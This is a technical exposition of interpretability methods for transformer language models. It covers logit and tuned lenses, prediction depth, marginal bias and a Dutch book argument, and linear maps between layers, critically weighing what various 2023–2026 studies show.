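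Neighbouring layers do seem to store output information in similar coordinates, so the decoders may be less separate than this suggests. On Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues applied the lens trained at one layer to the hidden states of another, and cross-entropy rose only modestly between nearby layers. But the layers of the vote-counting model also share coordinates, since a single lens that adds up whatever votes are present works at every layer.

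Better evidence comes from two of their experiments that need no fitted lens. In one, they compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time in every layer. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but that is far larger than expected by chance in a space of over eight million dimensions. In the other, they deleted one layer at a time, and only deleting the first layer noticeably raised perplexity.

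Updates tend to lower the loss, and on average text the model can do without almost any single layer. Both results fit iterative inference, but they don't show that the thing being updated is a guess, since copying in a missing vote would also tend to lower the loss. A cosine of 0.05 also means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, so most of the update could be unrelated to the immediate prediction.

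The average curve can also hide what happens to individual tokens. If each token's prediction improved suddenly at a single layer, but that layer differed from token to token, the average would still fall smoothly. The average can also improve while some predictions get worse. In the twelve-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens's average accuracy rose at every layer, reaching 39% at the last. But the lens ranked the correct token first at one or more layers for 47% of tokens, so at least 8% of tokens were right at some layer and wrong at the end. That is about one in six of the tokens that were ever right.

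Some of the apparent structure doesn't require training. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) reports that in GPT2-XL the top-ranked token stops changing first, then the second-ranked token at a later layer, and so on down the ranking. The same order appears in a GPT2-XL with random weights, so it doesn't show that the model has learned to settle its options in order of preference. A likely reason is that in a random list of scores, the gap between first and second is usually larger than the gap between second and third. As the running sum grows, each new update changes it relatively less, so the top rank, with the largest gap below it, would stop changing first.

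### Prediction depth

A claim about refinement is easier to test if it predicts something measured without the lens. Belrose and colleagues tried this with prediction depth, the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. If hard examples need more computation, they should have greater prediction depth.

The experiment's outside measure of an example's difficulty was the training step after which the model's final answer stopped changing. This step could be computed from the model's outputs alone because Pythia 12B has 143 evenly spaced public checkpoints. The team then used both lenses to find each example's prediction depth in the finished model, and correlated that depth with the step at which the model had learned the example.

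With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks, from 0.16 on RTE (whether one sentence implies another) to 0.66 on PiQA (physical common sense). The tuned lens had a higher correlation than the logit lens on 8 of the 11. The largest gap was on QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing), with 0.59 for the tuned lens and −0.34 for the logit lens.

The layer at which a tuned-lens readout settles is related to a property of the example that has nothing to do with fitting a lens, so it is not just an artifact of the decoder. A perplexity curve cannot show this relation, which is also a good reason to prefer the tuned lens for this purpose.

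It is less clear that the correlation reflects computation. Neither measure requires the settled answer to be correct. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, the model was right 53% of the time, close to guessing, yet the correlation was 0.41. A default answer could explain part of this. If a model favours one label both early in training and in its early layers, examples where that label is also the final answer will score as "learned early" and "settled early" without any reasoning about them. Such defaults exist. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that on a sentiment task, the tuned lens ranked "positive" above "negative", on average, until the last layer of Pythia 6.9B.

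Prediction depth is also only weakly correlated with whether the answer is wrong. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) measured this correlation in five models across several datasets. Almost all of the correlations (97%) were positive, but 80% were below 0.3.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested a finer measure against human reading times. Let $s_i$ be the surprisal that the tuned lens gives the actual word at layer $i$ of $L$. Their resolution depth is the average depth at which surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change:

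$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{i-1/2}{L}\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}$$

Two words can have the same final surprisal and different values of $D$. Over 81,957 words and ten models, people read the words with higher $D$ more slowly, even after controls for final surprisal and for the best single layer. Randomly shuffling the layers removed the gain from adding $D$, so the order of the layers carries information. Untrained networks, read with the logit lens, showed no gain. But the effect was tiny, about a third of the gain from adding the final distribution's entropy, and when Riccio and Maturo treated the eight text collections as a sample from many, the net gain was not statistically significant. A word that resolves late might be one on which the model revised its guess, or equally one for which the deciding information arrived late.

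### Stages read off the curves

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 divide the model's layers into stages. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* proposes that models "guess, then refine". At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, over 75% of the tuned lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Roughly 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer.

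However, the best readout of an uninformative hidden state is an average of final distributions, and common tokens rank highest in that average. So the early "guess" could come from the lens rather than the model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* argues that an artifact of the lens would appear at every layer, since the loss is the same at each one. But this artifact should fade with depth, as the hidden state holds more information. The paper also reports a control that cut the weight of "the" in the lens's training loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. This makes it unlikely that the loss simply overtrained the lens on frequent tokens, but it doesn't show whether the model or the lens produces these tokens when there is little context.

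The paper has much stronger evidence for a different pair of stages, because it includes an intervention. On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned lens showed the valid options rising to the top of the ranking in earlier layers, and a choice between them in later ones. The experimenters took the hidden state from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one. In three models, this switch occurred where the tuned lens had placed the boundary between the stages, but in Llama3-8B the lens placed the boundary too late.

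Claims about a model's decisions are shaky without an intervention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) traces the logit lens's probability for a word that the prompt forbids. The probability stays near zero through layer 21 of a 28-layer model, and the paper concludes that the model has not yet "decided" on any token. But GPT-Neo's logit-lens readouts were also uninterpretable before layer 21, even though a tuned lens found sensible predictions in the same hidden states. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the logits of four answer options at each layer and argues that models commit to an answer. However, one option will always rank first, even if all four scores are meaningless at that layer.

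Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, counts the layers between the one where the correct token first ranks top and the one where it stays there. The count was highest when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long prompt, which he takes to mean that the model needs more refinement in that case. He adds that middle layers may be doing something other than predicting the next token, in which case the count would not measure refinement.

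The final layers don't always sharpen the prediction either. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short family stories that ended just before a word such as "grandson". They used the logit lens to measure how close each hidden state was to a direct readout of the answer, rather than what later layers would compute from it. Family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through every model. After that, the entropy of the readout fell, then rose in the last layers, perhaps because those layers correct overconfidence.

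Curth and colleagues also swapped hidden states between altered versions of the stories to find when information about each relationship reached the final position. In some of the larger models, logit-lens accuracy rose several layers later on longer chains of relationships than on shorter ones. But in the stories used for the swaps, information from longer chains generally began to reach the final position earlier, so the late rise in accuracy did not show that the model began processing them late.

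## Marginal bias

KL divergence and perplexity score the readout in each context and then average the scores. Marginal bias averages the distributions first and compares only the averages. Belrose and colleagues used it to measure a fault they found in the logit lens even where its readouts looked sensible. Across a whole dataset, the lens gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did, and others less.

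Let $x$ range over every token position in the dataset. The two averages are

$$P(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\, p(v \mid x), \qquad Q_\ell(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\, q_\ell(v \mid x)$$

Each is a single distribution over the vocabulary. If $P(\text{the})$ is 0.05, then "the" gets 5% of the model's probability over the dataset as a whole. The marginal bias at layer $\ell$ is

$$B_\ell = D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\ell)$$

and it is zero only if the lens gives every token in the vocabulary the right average probability.

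The logit lens had a marginal bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the model's last layer kept in the decoder. The tuned lens's bias was much lower. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues measured a marginal bias of 0.0068 bits for the final output of Pythia 160M against that of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size.

A bias of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability for a token is typically lower than the model's by a factor of 16 (a geometric mean, with tokens weighted by $P$). At 0.0068 bits the factor is 1.005. For comparison, a readout that gives all 50,257 tokens in GPT-Neo's vocabulary the same probability has a marginal bias of 15.6 bits minus the entropy of $P$. Token frequencies in English text have an entropy of very roughly 10 or 11 bits, so the uniform readout would have a bias of about 5 bits. By this measure, the logit lens at most layers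 of GPT-Neo was hardly closer to the model's token frequencies than the uniform readout.

### A lower limit on disagreement

KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence between two averages is never more than the average of the divergences:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\ell) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\ell(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The mean KL divergence between the logit lens's output and GPT-Neo's final output must have been at least 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A large marginal bias proves that the lens disagrees with the model.

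A second proof of the same inequality gives the score a more practical meaning. Take any readout, multiply each token's probability by the fixed ratio $P(v)/Q_\ell(v)$, and divide by whatever makes the result add up to one. That divisor is

$$Z(x) = \sum_v q_\ell(v \mid x)\,\frac{P(v)}{Q_\ell(v)}$$

and the corrected readout $q'_\ell$ has a mean KL of

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q'_\ell) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) - B_\ell + \mathbb{E}_x \log_2 Z(x)$$

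The average of $Z$ over all contexts is 1, and the logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log_2 Z$ is at most 0. The correction therefore lowers the mean KL by at least the marginal bias $B_\ell$. Since the corrected mean KL can't be negative, the original mean KL was at least $B_\ell$.

The correction uses the same list of ratios for every context, regardless of the hidden state. In most layers of GPT-Neo, it would reduce the logit lens's KL by at least 4 to 5 bits. When a tuned lens beats the logit lens by several bits, some or even all of the improvement could come from such a correction.

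### Why a small value proves little

The inequality does not show that a lens with a small bias agrees with the model. Suppose the model outputs (0.9, 0.1) in half of its contexts and (0.1, 0.9) in the other half, so that $P$ is (0.5, 0.5). A decoder that always returns (0.5, 0.5) has no marginal bias, though its output carries no information about the context. Another decoder swaps the two probabilities, returning (0.1, 0.9) when the model outputs (0.9, 0.1) and vice versa. It diverges from the model by 2.54 bits in every context and always ranks the model's less likely token first, but its average output is also (0.5, 0.5), so its marginal bias is zero too.

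On real text, Pythia 160M is a much weaker predictor than Pythia 12B, yet their average output distributions are almost identical. A model can learn overall token frequencies long before it learns to predict which token fits a given context.

Training also tends to remove marginal bias, whatever the hidden state contains. Suppose that a decoder ends in a softmax and adds a separate trainable constant to each token's logit. The derivative of the mean KL with respect to the constant for token $v$ is proportional to $Q_\ell(v) - P(v)$. At the optimum this derivative is zero for every token, so the marginal bias is exactly zero, even if the decoder's input is random noise.

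The tuned lens's constant is the vector $b_\ell$, which has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens and goes through the normalization step before it reaches the logits, so it can match the average distribution only approximately. Still, a low marginal bias in a tuned lens is mostly a sign that the training worked.

### The Dutch book argument

Belrose and colleagues thought the bias mattered for interpretation as well as accuracy. They argued that it prevents us from treating the logit lens's readouts as a belief that the model updates from layer to layer. The argument runs as follows:

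1. A rational agent's beliefs do not move over time in a direction that is easy to predict.
2. A biased lens's readouts do move in such a direction across the layers.
3. Therefore, the readouts do not trace the beliefs of a rational agent responding to new evidence.

A Dutch book argument supports the first premise. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts as fair but that together guarantee them a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such bets in the 1920s and 1930s to defend the laws of probability as rules for belief. Suppose someone gives rain on Saturday a 30% chance today, but already knows that they will give it 60% tomorrow. A bettor can give them 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, sell it back for 60 cents the next day, and keep the 30-cent profit whether or not it rains.

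Something similar works against a biased lens. As Belrose and colleagues put it, one could bet that the next token will be among those the lens systematically underweights, and make unlimited profit in expectation. The corrected readout $q'_\ell$ shows how fast. Imagine a bookmaker who pays $1/q_\ell(v \mid x)$ dollars for each dollar staked on token $v$, and a bettor who divides all their money among the tokens according to $q'_\ell$. If the tokens come from the model's own distribution, the bettor's money doubles at least $B_\ell$ times per token, on average. With a bias of 4 bits it grows by a factor of 16 per token, and the bettor needs only the posted odds and the list of ratios, not the text. (This isn't strictly a Dutch book, since the bettor can lose on any one token, but over a long text a profit is practically certain.)

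The first premise rests on a theorem. If each belief is the probability of an event given all the evidence so far, and no evidence is ever lost, then the expected value of the next belief equals the current belief. Each layer's average probability for a token over all contexts would then equal the last layer's average, and the marginal bias would be zero.

But that expectation uses the agent's own probabilities, whereas marginal bias averages over a dataset. Someone who wrongly believes that a loaded coin is fair will, quite rationally, change their mind in a direction that anyone who knows about the loading can predict. A layer's readout could in principle drift for the same reason. This explanation isn't very convincing for GPT-Neo, because the frequencies of common tokens are among the easiest facts to learn from text.

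A more serious problem is that the whole prompt is available to a transformer from the start, so its later layers work out the consequences of that prompt rather than receive new evidence in the ordinary sense. A person who revises their estimate of 17 × 24 after a minute's thought has also learned nothing new about the world, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to either case. For reasoners with limited computation, a reasonable requirement is that their estimates shouldn't drift in any direction that takes little computation to predict. This is why it matters that Belrose and colleagues wrote of an "easily predictable" direction. A constant skew towards certain tokens is about as easy to predict as a pattern can be. The premise is therefore still reasonable in this weaker form, and a bias of 4 to 5 bits violates it.

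The second premise holds because the last layer's readout is the final output, so any token that a lens overweights on average at an earlier layer must lose probability on average by the last layer. However, the direction of the bias could differ between kinds of text, so a bias measured on web pages may be a poor guide to predictions on computer code.

The conclusion is about the readouts, and the model could still have beliefs. Its hidden state could encode a sensible estimate that the logit lens distorts in the same way every time. In GPT-Neo, the tuned lens produced sensible predictions from the same hidden states with much less bias, so the logit lens caused at least part of the bias.

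An unbiased sequence of readouts is not necessarily a belief. In the vote-counting model, before the model has counted anything, the best affine readout gives "yes" a probability of 50% with no votes stored, 75% or 25% after one vote, and so on. A rational observer of the votes would hold exactly these probabilities, but here they exist only in the lens.

### Bias within a topic

Zero marginal bias is a weak condition, even as a test of the readouts. Suppose half of a dataset is in English and half in French, and the model gives "the" an average probability of 6% in the English half and almost nothing in the French half. A lens that gives "the" 3% everywhere has no marginal bias on that token, because it matches the model's average over the whole dataset, but its probability is on average too low in English and too high in French.

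One could catch this by measuring the bias separately within groups of contexts. Let $w_g$ be the share of contexts in group $g$, and let $P_g$ and $Q_{\ell,g}$ be the averages within that group. By the same convexity,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\ell) \;\le\; \sum_g w_g\, D_{KL}(P_g\,\|\,Q_{\ell,g}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$$

The middle quantity equals the marginal bias when all contexts form one group, and the mean KL when each context is its own group. Splitting groups further never lowers it, so the marginal bias is its minimum and the mean KL is its maximum. A researcher could choose a grouping in between that suits the question, such as by topic, language or current token.

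A bettor who can see the hidden state can exploit any readout that differs from the average of the final distributions over all contexts that share that state. This average is also the readout that minimizes KL divergence. So someone who takes the Dutch book argument seriously should want the lens with the lowest possible KL, and should treat low marginal bias as the easiest part of the test.

### A correction that ignores the context

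Belrose and colleagues arrived at the tuned lens in two steps, and the first was a correction for bias alone:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ came second.

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that second step makes almost no difference in roughly the first third of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experimenters compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens at 25 evenly spaced depths. For each vocabulary token, a lens has one direction in the hidden state, and moving along it raises that token's score. The experimenters measured the cosine similarity between two lenses' directions for the same token and averaged it over the vocabulary. They also ran the lenses on held-out text and measured how far the readouts diverged and how often the top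 tokens matched.

In the first third of the model, no two lenses agreed on their readouts. The top tokens almost never matched, and the KL divergence between readouts was high for every pair. But the logit lens's and tuned lens's token directions had a cosine similarity of around 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. (The Jacobian lens's directions were nearly at right angles to both.)

The two lenses can have nearly the same directions but very different readouts because the cosine compares only their linear parts and leaves out $b_\ell$. When the experimenters removed $b_\ell$ from the tuned lens, the KL divergence between its readouts and the logit lens's fell to nearly zero. The paper concludes that the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity at these depths, and that the tuned lens's whole predictive advantage over the logit lens comes from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

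The test without $b_\ell$ is much better evidence for this than the cosine. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) showed that judging a lens by its matrix can be misleading. They trained lenses on GPT-2 Small whose matrix could differ from the identity only by a low-rank update, meaning one that acts through a small number of directions. At the last layer, a lens with 64 such directions had a KL to the final output within 7% of an ordinary tuned lens's. But the ordinary lens's difference from the identity was far from low rank, and reducing that difference to 64 directions after training raised the lens's KL by 54%. Two quite different matrices gave nearly equal predictions because a lens only has to be right on the hidden states that the model produces. Comparing readouts on real text, as in the test on Sonnet 4.5, avoids this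 problem.

With an identity matrix, the lens adds $b_\ell$ to the unchanged hidden state before the unembedding, so "ignores the input" is true of the added constant but a little too strong for the lens as a whole. How much the readout varies depends on how large the hidden state is compared with $b_\ell$. If $b_\ell$ is much larger, the readout will be almost the same in every context.

The finding may not carry over to other models either. A low-rank lens also starts from the identity and has its own constant vector, so it could exactly match a tuned lens of the form "identity plus constant". After the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the 64-direction lens and the full tuned lens had the same top token only 56.7% of the time. If both readouts were constant, they would agree either always or never, so at least one of them varied with the context. Near-ties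 between common tokens could explain some of the disagreement, but hardly the variation between contexts.

In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens has 9.0% accuracy after the first layer. Always guessing the most common token would probably be right about 5% of the time on ordinary English text, so this result also suggests that the lens's predictions depend partly on the input.

### Do early layers guess frequent tokens?

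*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* claims that early layers begin by guessing frequent tokens. The bias-term finding is relevant to this claim because the best constant readout, $P$, ranks those tokens highest. A lens that relied mostly on its constant would therefore show them regardless of what the early layers compute.

The paper attributes this bias to the limited information available in the early layers. Few attention layers have run, so little of the context has reached the current position, and the model hasn't yet used the facts stored in its middle layers. With so little information, the best strategy is to rely on how common each token is, and the paper says the pressures of pretraining naturally produce this strategy.

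It is hard to see what would push a model's first layer to predict the next token. Pretraining scores only the final output, so a first layer that copies useful information for later layers does as well as one that also predicts "the". Training the lens, however, does reward a good guess at the first layer.

A constant could easily produce such a guess. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in the unembedding encodes how frequent each token is in the training text. If $d$ is a suitably scaled vector in that direction, then

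$$\mathrm{softmax}(W d) \approx p_{\text{unigram}}$$

where $W$ is the unembedding (here with one row per token) and $p_{\text{unigram}}$ is the distribution of token frequencies. They found $d$ by linear regression on the unembedding alone, without running the model. It was present in every family they examined, including Pythia, where it appeared within the first few thousand training steps. A tuned lens therefore only has to put enough of $d$ into $b_\ell$, and frequent tokens will rise to the top whatever the hidden state. Finished models use constants in a similar way: *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that bias parameters near the output of BERT and GPT-2 adjust the predictions for word frequency.

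*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* includes two experiments meant to rule out the lens as the cause of its results. The first in effect measures marginal bias token by token. For four layers of Pythia 6.9B, it compares each token's average probability in a lens's readouts with its average probability in the final output. The tuned lens matched the final output closely, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far less probability than the final output did in the early layers. The paper infers that the tuned lens doesn't put extra probability on frequent tokens.

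That inference is correct about average probabilities, but a lens that returned $P$ in every context would pass the test perfectly. Suppose that "the" has the highest average probability, at 5%. This lens would rank "the" first in every context. The model gives "the" the same average probability, but concentrates it in a few contexts, so the token seldom ranks first. Frequent tokens can therefore rank first in many early readouts without any change in their average probability.

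The second experiment is the control that cut the weight of "the" in the lens's training loss, giving it about as much influence on training as a token between the 101st and the 1,000th most frequent. "The" still topped the early readouts far more often than tokens that really have that frequency. This is better evidence, since a constant that had learned each token's frequency separately should have lost most of its preference for "the". But a tuned lens doesn't have a separate constant for each token. If its vector $b_\ell$ raises commas, "of" and "and" along the shared frequency direction, it will also raise "the", even if training hardly rewards that. Training could still have lowered "the" separately, so this explanation is only a possibility.

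Some of the paper's results are evidence against purely constant early readouts. A constant readout would always have the same top token, but in Pythia 6.9B's early layers "the" was only the second most common top token, and about a tenth of top tokens were outside the thousand most frequent. The lens must therefore have been responding to something in the hidden state, quite possibly the identity of the current token. Pythia's early readouts most likely combine a large constant that favors frequent tokens with smaller adjustments that depend on the input. In Sonnet 4.5, these adjustments may be smaller or absent.

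A model could plausibly fall back on token frequencies. Liu and colleagues measured how much of $d$ the model's last vector before the unembedding contains, an amount they call $\lambda$. In Llama models, $\lambda$ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context built up. It stayed high throughout when they shuffled the tokens of each passage. When they switched to an unrelated article halfway, it jumped and then fell again. So the final output does rely on token frequencies when the context is uninformative. It is still unclear whether the early hidden states also reflect these frequencies or whether the lens adds them.

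The same measurement could help to answer it. Write $\bar h_\ell$ for the average hidden state at layer $\ell$. The vector that a tuned lens passes on to the normalization and unembedding is then

$$A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell = A_\ell(h_\ell - \bar h_\ell) + A_\ell \bar h_\ell + b_\ell$$

and one can measure how much of $d$ each term contributes. If it comes almost entirely from $b_\ell$, the lens supplies the frequent tokens. If it comes from $A_\ell(h_\ell - \bar h_\ell)$, and is larger in shuffled text than in coherent text, then the early layers really do hold more of a frequency-based guess when they have less to go on.

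The contribution of $A_\ell \bar h_\ell$ is harder to interpret. Belrose and colleagues point out that a probe can use a direction in which the hidden state hardly varies as an implicit bias term, even if that direction carries no information about the input. A large contribution from the average hidden state could therefore be a default guess built into the model, or just an offset that is useful to the lens.

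Deciding between these explanations would require an intervention. Liu and colleagues changed $\lambda$ while a model was running. Reducing it improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, while increasing it made them worse, as did changes of the same size in random directions. But $\lambda$ describes the vector that directly produces the output, so changing it should be expected to affect the answers. A more informative experiment would remove from an early hidden state whatever the lens decodes as a preference for frequent tokens, then run the remaining layers. If the early layers make a guess that later layers refine, the final output should shift away from frequent tokens, at least where the context offers little else. If the output stays the same, the later layers were not building on such a guess.

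## Linear maps from one layer to another

KL divergence, perplexity and marginal bias all compare distributions over tokens. With a linear shortcut map, researchers can also compare the hidden state that the map predicts with the one that the model computes. A map can predict almost all of a hidden state and still give a useless readout, so this comparison is not simply a stricter test, even though a vector of 1,600 numbers can hold far more than a choice of next token. Even a map that does well on both kinds of comparison is weak evidence about what the layers in between were doing.

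### Fitting a map

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a map for every pair of layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 and in BERT, an older 24-layer model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. For a source layer $\ell$ and a later layer $m$, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on 9,000 random sentences from Wikipedia.
2. In each sentence they picked one random position and recorded its hidden state at both layers. With BERT, they first blanked out the word at that position.
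3. They found the matrix $A$ that minimizes $\sum_s \|A h_\ell^{(s)} - h_m^{(s)}\|^2$ over the sentences $s$.
4. They scored the matrix on 3,000 other sentences.

When $m$ is the last layer, the usual final steps turn the predicted vector into token probabilities, and the map becomes a lens. The baseline copies the hidden state unchanged. For GPT-2, copying to the last layer is the same as the logit lens.

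Scoring on new sentences matters because, with 1,600 coefficients for each coordinate of the target in GPT-2 and 9,000 examples, a regression on pure noise would explain about 18% of the variance in the data used to fit it.

Like a tuned lens, the map takes only the hidden state at one position as input, but it has no constant term.

Least squares can be solved exactly, but a tuned lens is trained by gradient descent. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a linear map trained this way can fit much worse than the best linear map. The paper fits maps to the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every position separately. In GPT-2, the variance of that part's inputs is about 30 million times larger in the direction where they vary most than in the direction where they vary least, and gradient descent converges very slowly on such data. Some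 of a tuned lens's training error could have the same cause.

### R-squared, Precision@k and surprisal

Yom Din and colleagues scored the predicted hidden states by r-squared, computed for each coordinate and then averaged over all $d$ of them:

$$r^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_s \big(\hat h_i^{(s)} - h_i^{(s)}\big)^2}{\sum_s \big(h_i^{(s)} - \bar h_i\big)^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the prediction, $h$ is the true hidden state and $\bar h$ is its average. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always predicts the average scores 0. Copying can score below 0 because it is not fitted to the data.

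They scored the readouts in two ways. Precision@k is how often the readout's top token is among the model's $k$ most likely tokens. Top-k agreement is how often the model's top token is among the readout's $k$ most likely tokens, so the two are the same at $k=1$. Surprisal is $-\log p(v)$, where $v$ is the readout's top token and $p$ is the model's final output distribution.

For example, suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, and the readout ranks "dog" first. The readout fails at Precision@1 and passes at Precision@5, with a surprisal of 1.74 bits. Even if it had ranked "cat" first, its surprisal would have been 0.74 bits, so the lowest possible surprisal depends on how confident the model is. Precision@k and surprisal both depend only on the readout's top token.

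### What the maps achieved

The fitted map had a higher r-squared than copying throughout both models. In BERT, copying failed completely between most layers. This may be partly because BERT normalizes the running sum after every addition, which makes its coordinates less likely to stay stable.

The fitted map also improved the readouts. In GPT-2's early layers, its top token matched the model's in 28% to 45% of cases and was among the model's top ten in 62% to 82%. Up to layer 44, its rate of top-token matches (Precision@1) was more than 20 percentage points higher than copying's. In BERT's first ten layers, Precision@$k$ was close to zero for copying at every $k$ and between 8% and 52% for the fitted map.

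The figures for $k=10$ are less impressive than they look, because a common word like "the" is often in the model's top ten. As with KL divergence, a score of 62% means little unless it is compared with the score of the best constant readout.

Yom Din and colleagues also checked BERT's readouts by hand. They read the top five tokens at 25 depths for 50 sentences, which gave 1,250 lists for each method. The plausibility rate was 85.4% for the fitted map and 52.8% for copying. Copying gave more plausible tokens than the map in fewer than 4.3% of cases.

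"Plausible" here meant grammatically possible in the sentence, which is a weak standard. For the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in ___", BERT's own top five predictions were all months. At layer 12, the fitted map's top five were all years, while copying gave words like "cyclist" and "emergencies". At layer 4, the fitted map's list included "time", "it" and "her". The readouts do become more sensible, but a plausible list may have no words in common with the model's own.

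They then used the maps for early exit, where the model stops once an intermediate readout is confident enough, as measured by the gap between its two highest probabilities. With the threshold set so that the early answer matched the model's top token 95% of the time, the 24-layer GPT-2 saved 13.8% of its layers with the fitted map and 5.9% with copying. For BERT, the savings were 20% and 14.6%.

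These results show that the map can replace skipped layers with little computation when one needs only the prediction at that position. The saving is modest, since GPT-2 still ran nearly 21 of its 24 layers on average. Generating a long text would require more of the map, because later positions also use this position's hidden states at the skipped layers, and a map that gives the right token could still produce a vector that works poorly for those later positions.

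### Why r-squared and output agreement diverge

R-squared weights every coordinate of the hidden state equally, but the unembedding does not. If the predicted final state is off by a vector $e$, the logits are off by $eW_U$ (leaving normalization aside). A large error therefore has almost no effect on the readout if the unembedding maps it close to zero, and it leaves the probabilities unchanged if it raises every logit by the same amount.

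Suppose the final hidden state has 100 uncorrelated coordinates and the output depends on only one of them. A map that predicts the other 99 perfectly but always gives the average for that one has an r-squared of 0.99, yet its readout is the same in every context. If a map instead predicts that one perfectly and gives the average for the rest, its r-squared is only 0.01, but its readout has zero KL divergence from the model's output.

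The averaged r-squared also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and a map predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all. The average r-squared is 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each new coordinate a variance of 50.5 and an error variance of 0.5, which raises the average r-squared to 0.99 without changing the model or the map.

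Adding up the squared errors of all coordinates before dividing by the total variance removes the dependence on axes. This pooled r-squared is 0.99 in either description, but the directions with the largest variance dominate it, and those need not be the ones the model relies on. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports an experiment that kept only the eight highest-variance directions out of 768. They held 95% of the variance, yet the model's perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441, an increase in loss of more than 6 bits per token.

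In practice, the two kinds of score are often correlated. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) measured the error of simple approximations to each layer's update and the KL divergence that this error caused at the output, and found a strong correlation between the two across models. But where the errors were largest, the correlation for linear maps was only 0.06. In those cases, a small neural network had nearly the same relative error as the linear map (0.57 against 0.62) but caused only a third of the KL divergence.

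Yom Din and colleagues saw the same divergence when they built hybrids of the 24-layer GPT-2 that ran some layers and replaced others with fitted maps. They chose which layers to replace by multiplying the maps' r-squared values. This worked well for hybrids that ran up to about half of the layers. Among hybrids that ran more layers, some choices with a lower r-squared matched the model's top token more often.

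### How much comes from the residual connection

A linear fit between neighbouring layers gets a very high r-squared almost automatically. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) measured the best linear fit between neighbouring layers in GPT, Llama, OPT, BLOOM and other models, and found a pooled r-squared of around 0.99 on centred hidden states.

Copying the hidden state unchanged can produce such a number. Suppose a layer's update is uncorrelated with the hidden state it is added to and a tenth of its size, so that it has 1% of the variance. Copying then explains 1/1.01 of the variance in the next hidden state, or about 99%. This holds even if the update is pure noise or a complicated nonlinear function.

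Razzhigaev and colleagues recognized this. They found that the updates were small compared with the running sum, and that linearity dropped significantly when they fitted the updates alone. They also note that nearly linear layers can combine into a nonlinear map. With 20 uncorrelated updates like those in the example, copying the starting state explains 1/1.2, or 83%, of the variance at the end, even though copying across each single step scored 0.99 or better.

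The updates themselves vary in how linear they are. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* reports r-squared values for linear fits to the feed-forward blocks of twelve-layer GPT-2, excluding the residual connection. The values are 0.996 in the third layer, 0.40 in the sixth, 0.22 in the ninth and 0.71 in the last. A Pythia model of the same size has a different profile, so the near-linearity of particular layers seems to be learned rather than a consequence of the architecture.

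Yom Din and colleagues point out that their fitted maps did much better than copying the hidden state. The residual connection therefore does not explain all of the linear structure, and they have no explanation for the rest. Some of the rest may be fairly trivial, because copying is a weak baseline that misses even a constant vector that the later layers always add. Copying the hidden state and adding the average update would be a fairer comparison.

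### Do the skipped layers do little?

Skipped layers can change the hidden state a great deal even when a linear map fits them well. In BERT, copying the hidden state past these layers fails because they change it so much, while a fitted map does better because part of the change is predictable. A linear map can rotate, combine and erase information, so even a perfect fit would only mean that the layers act linearly on the text in the sample.

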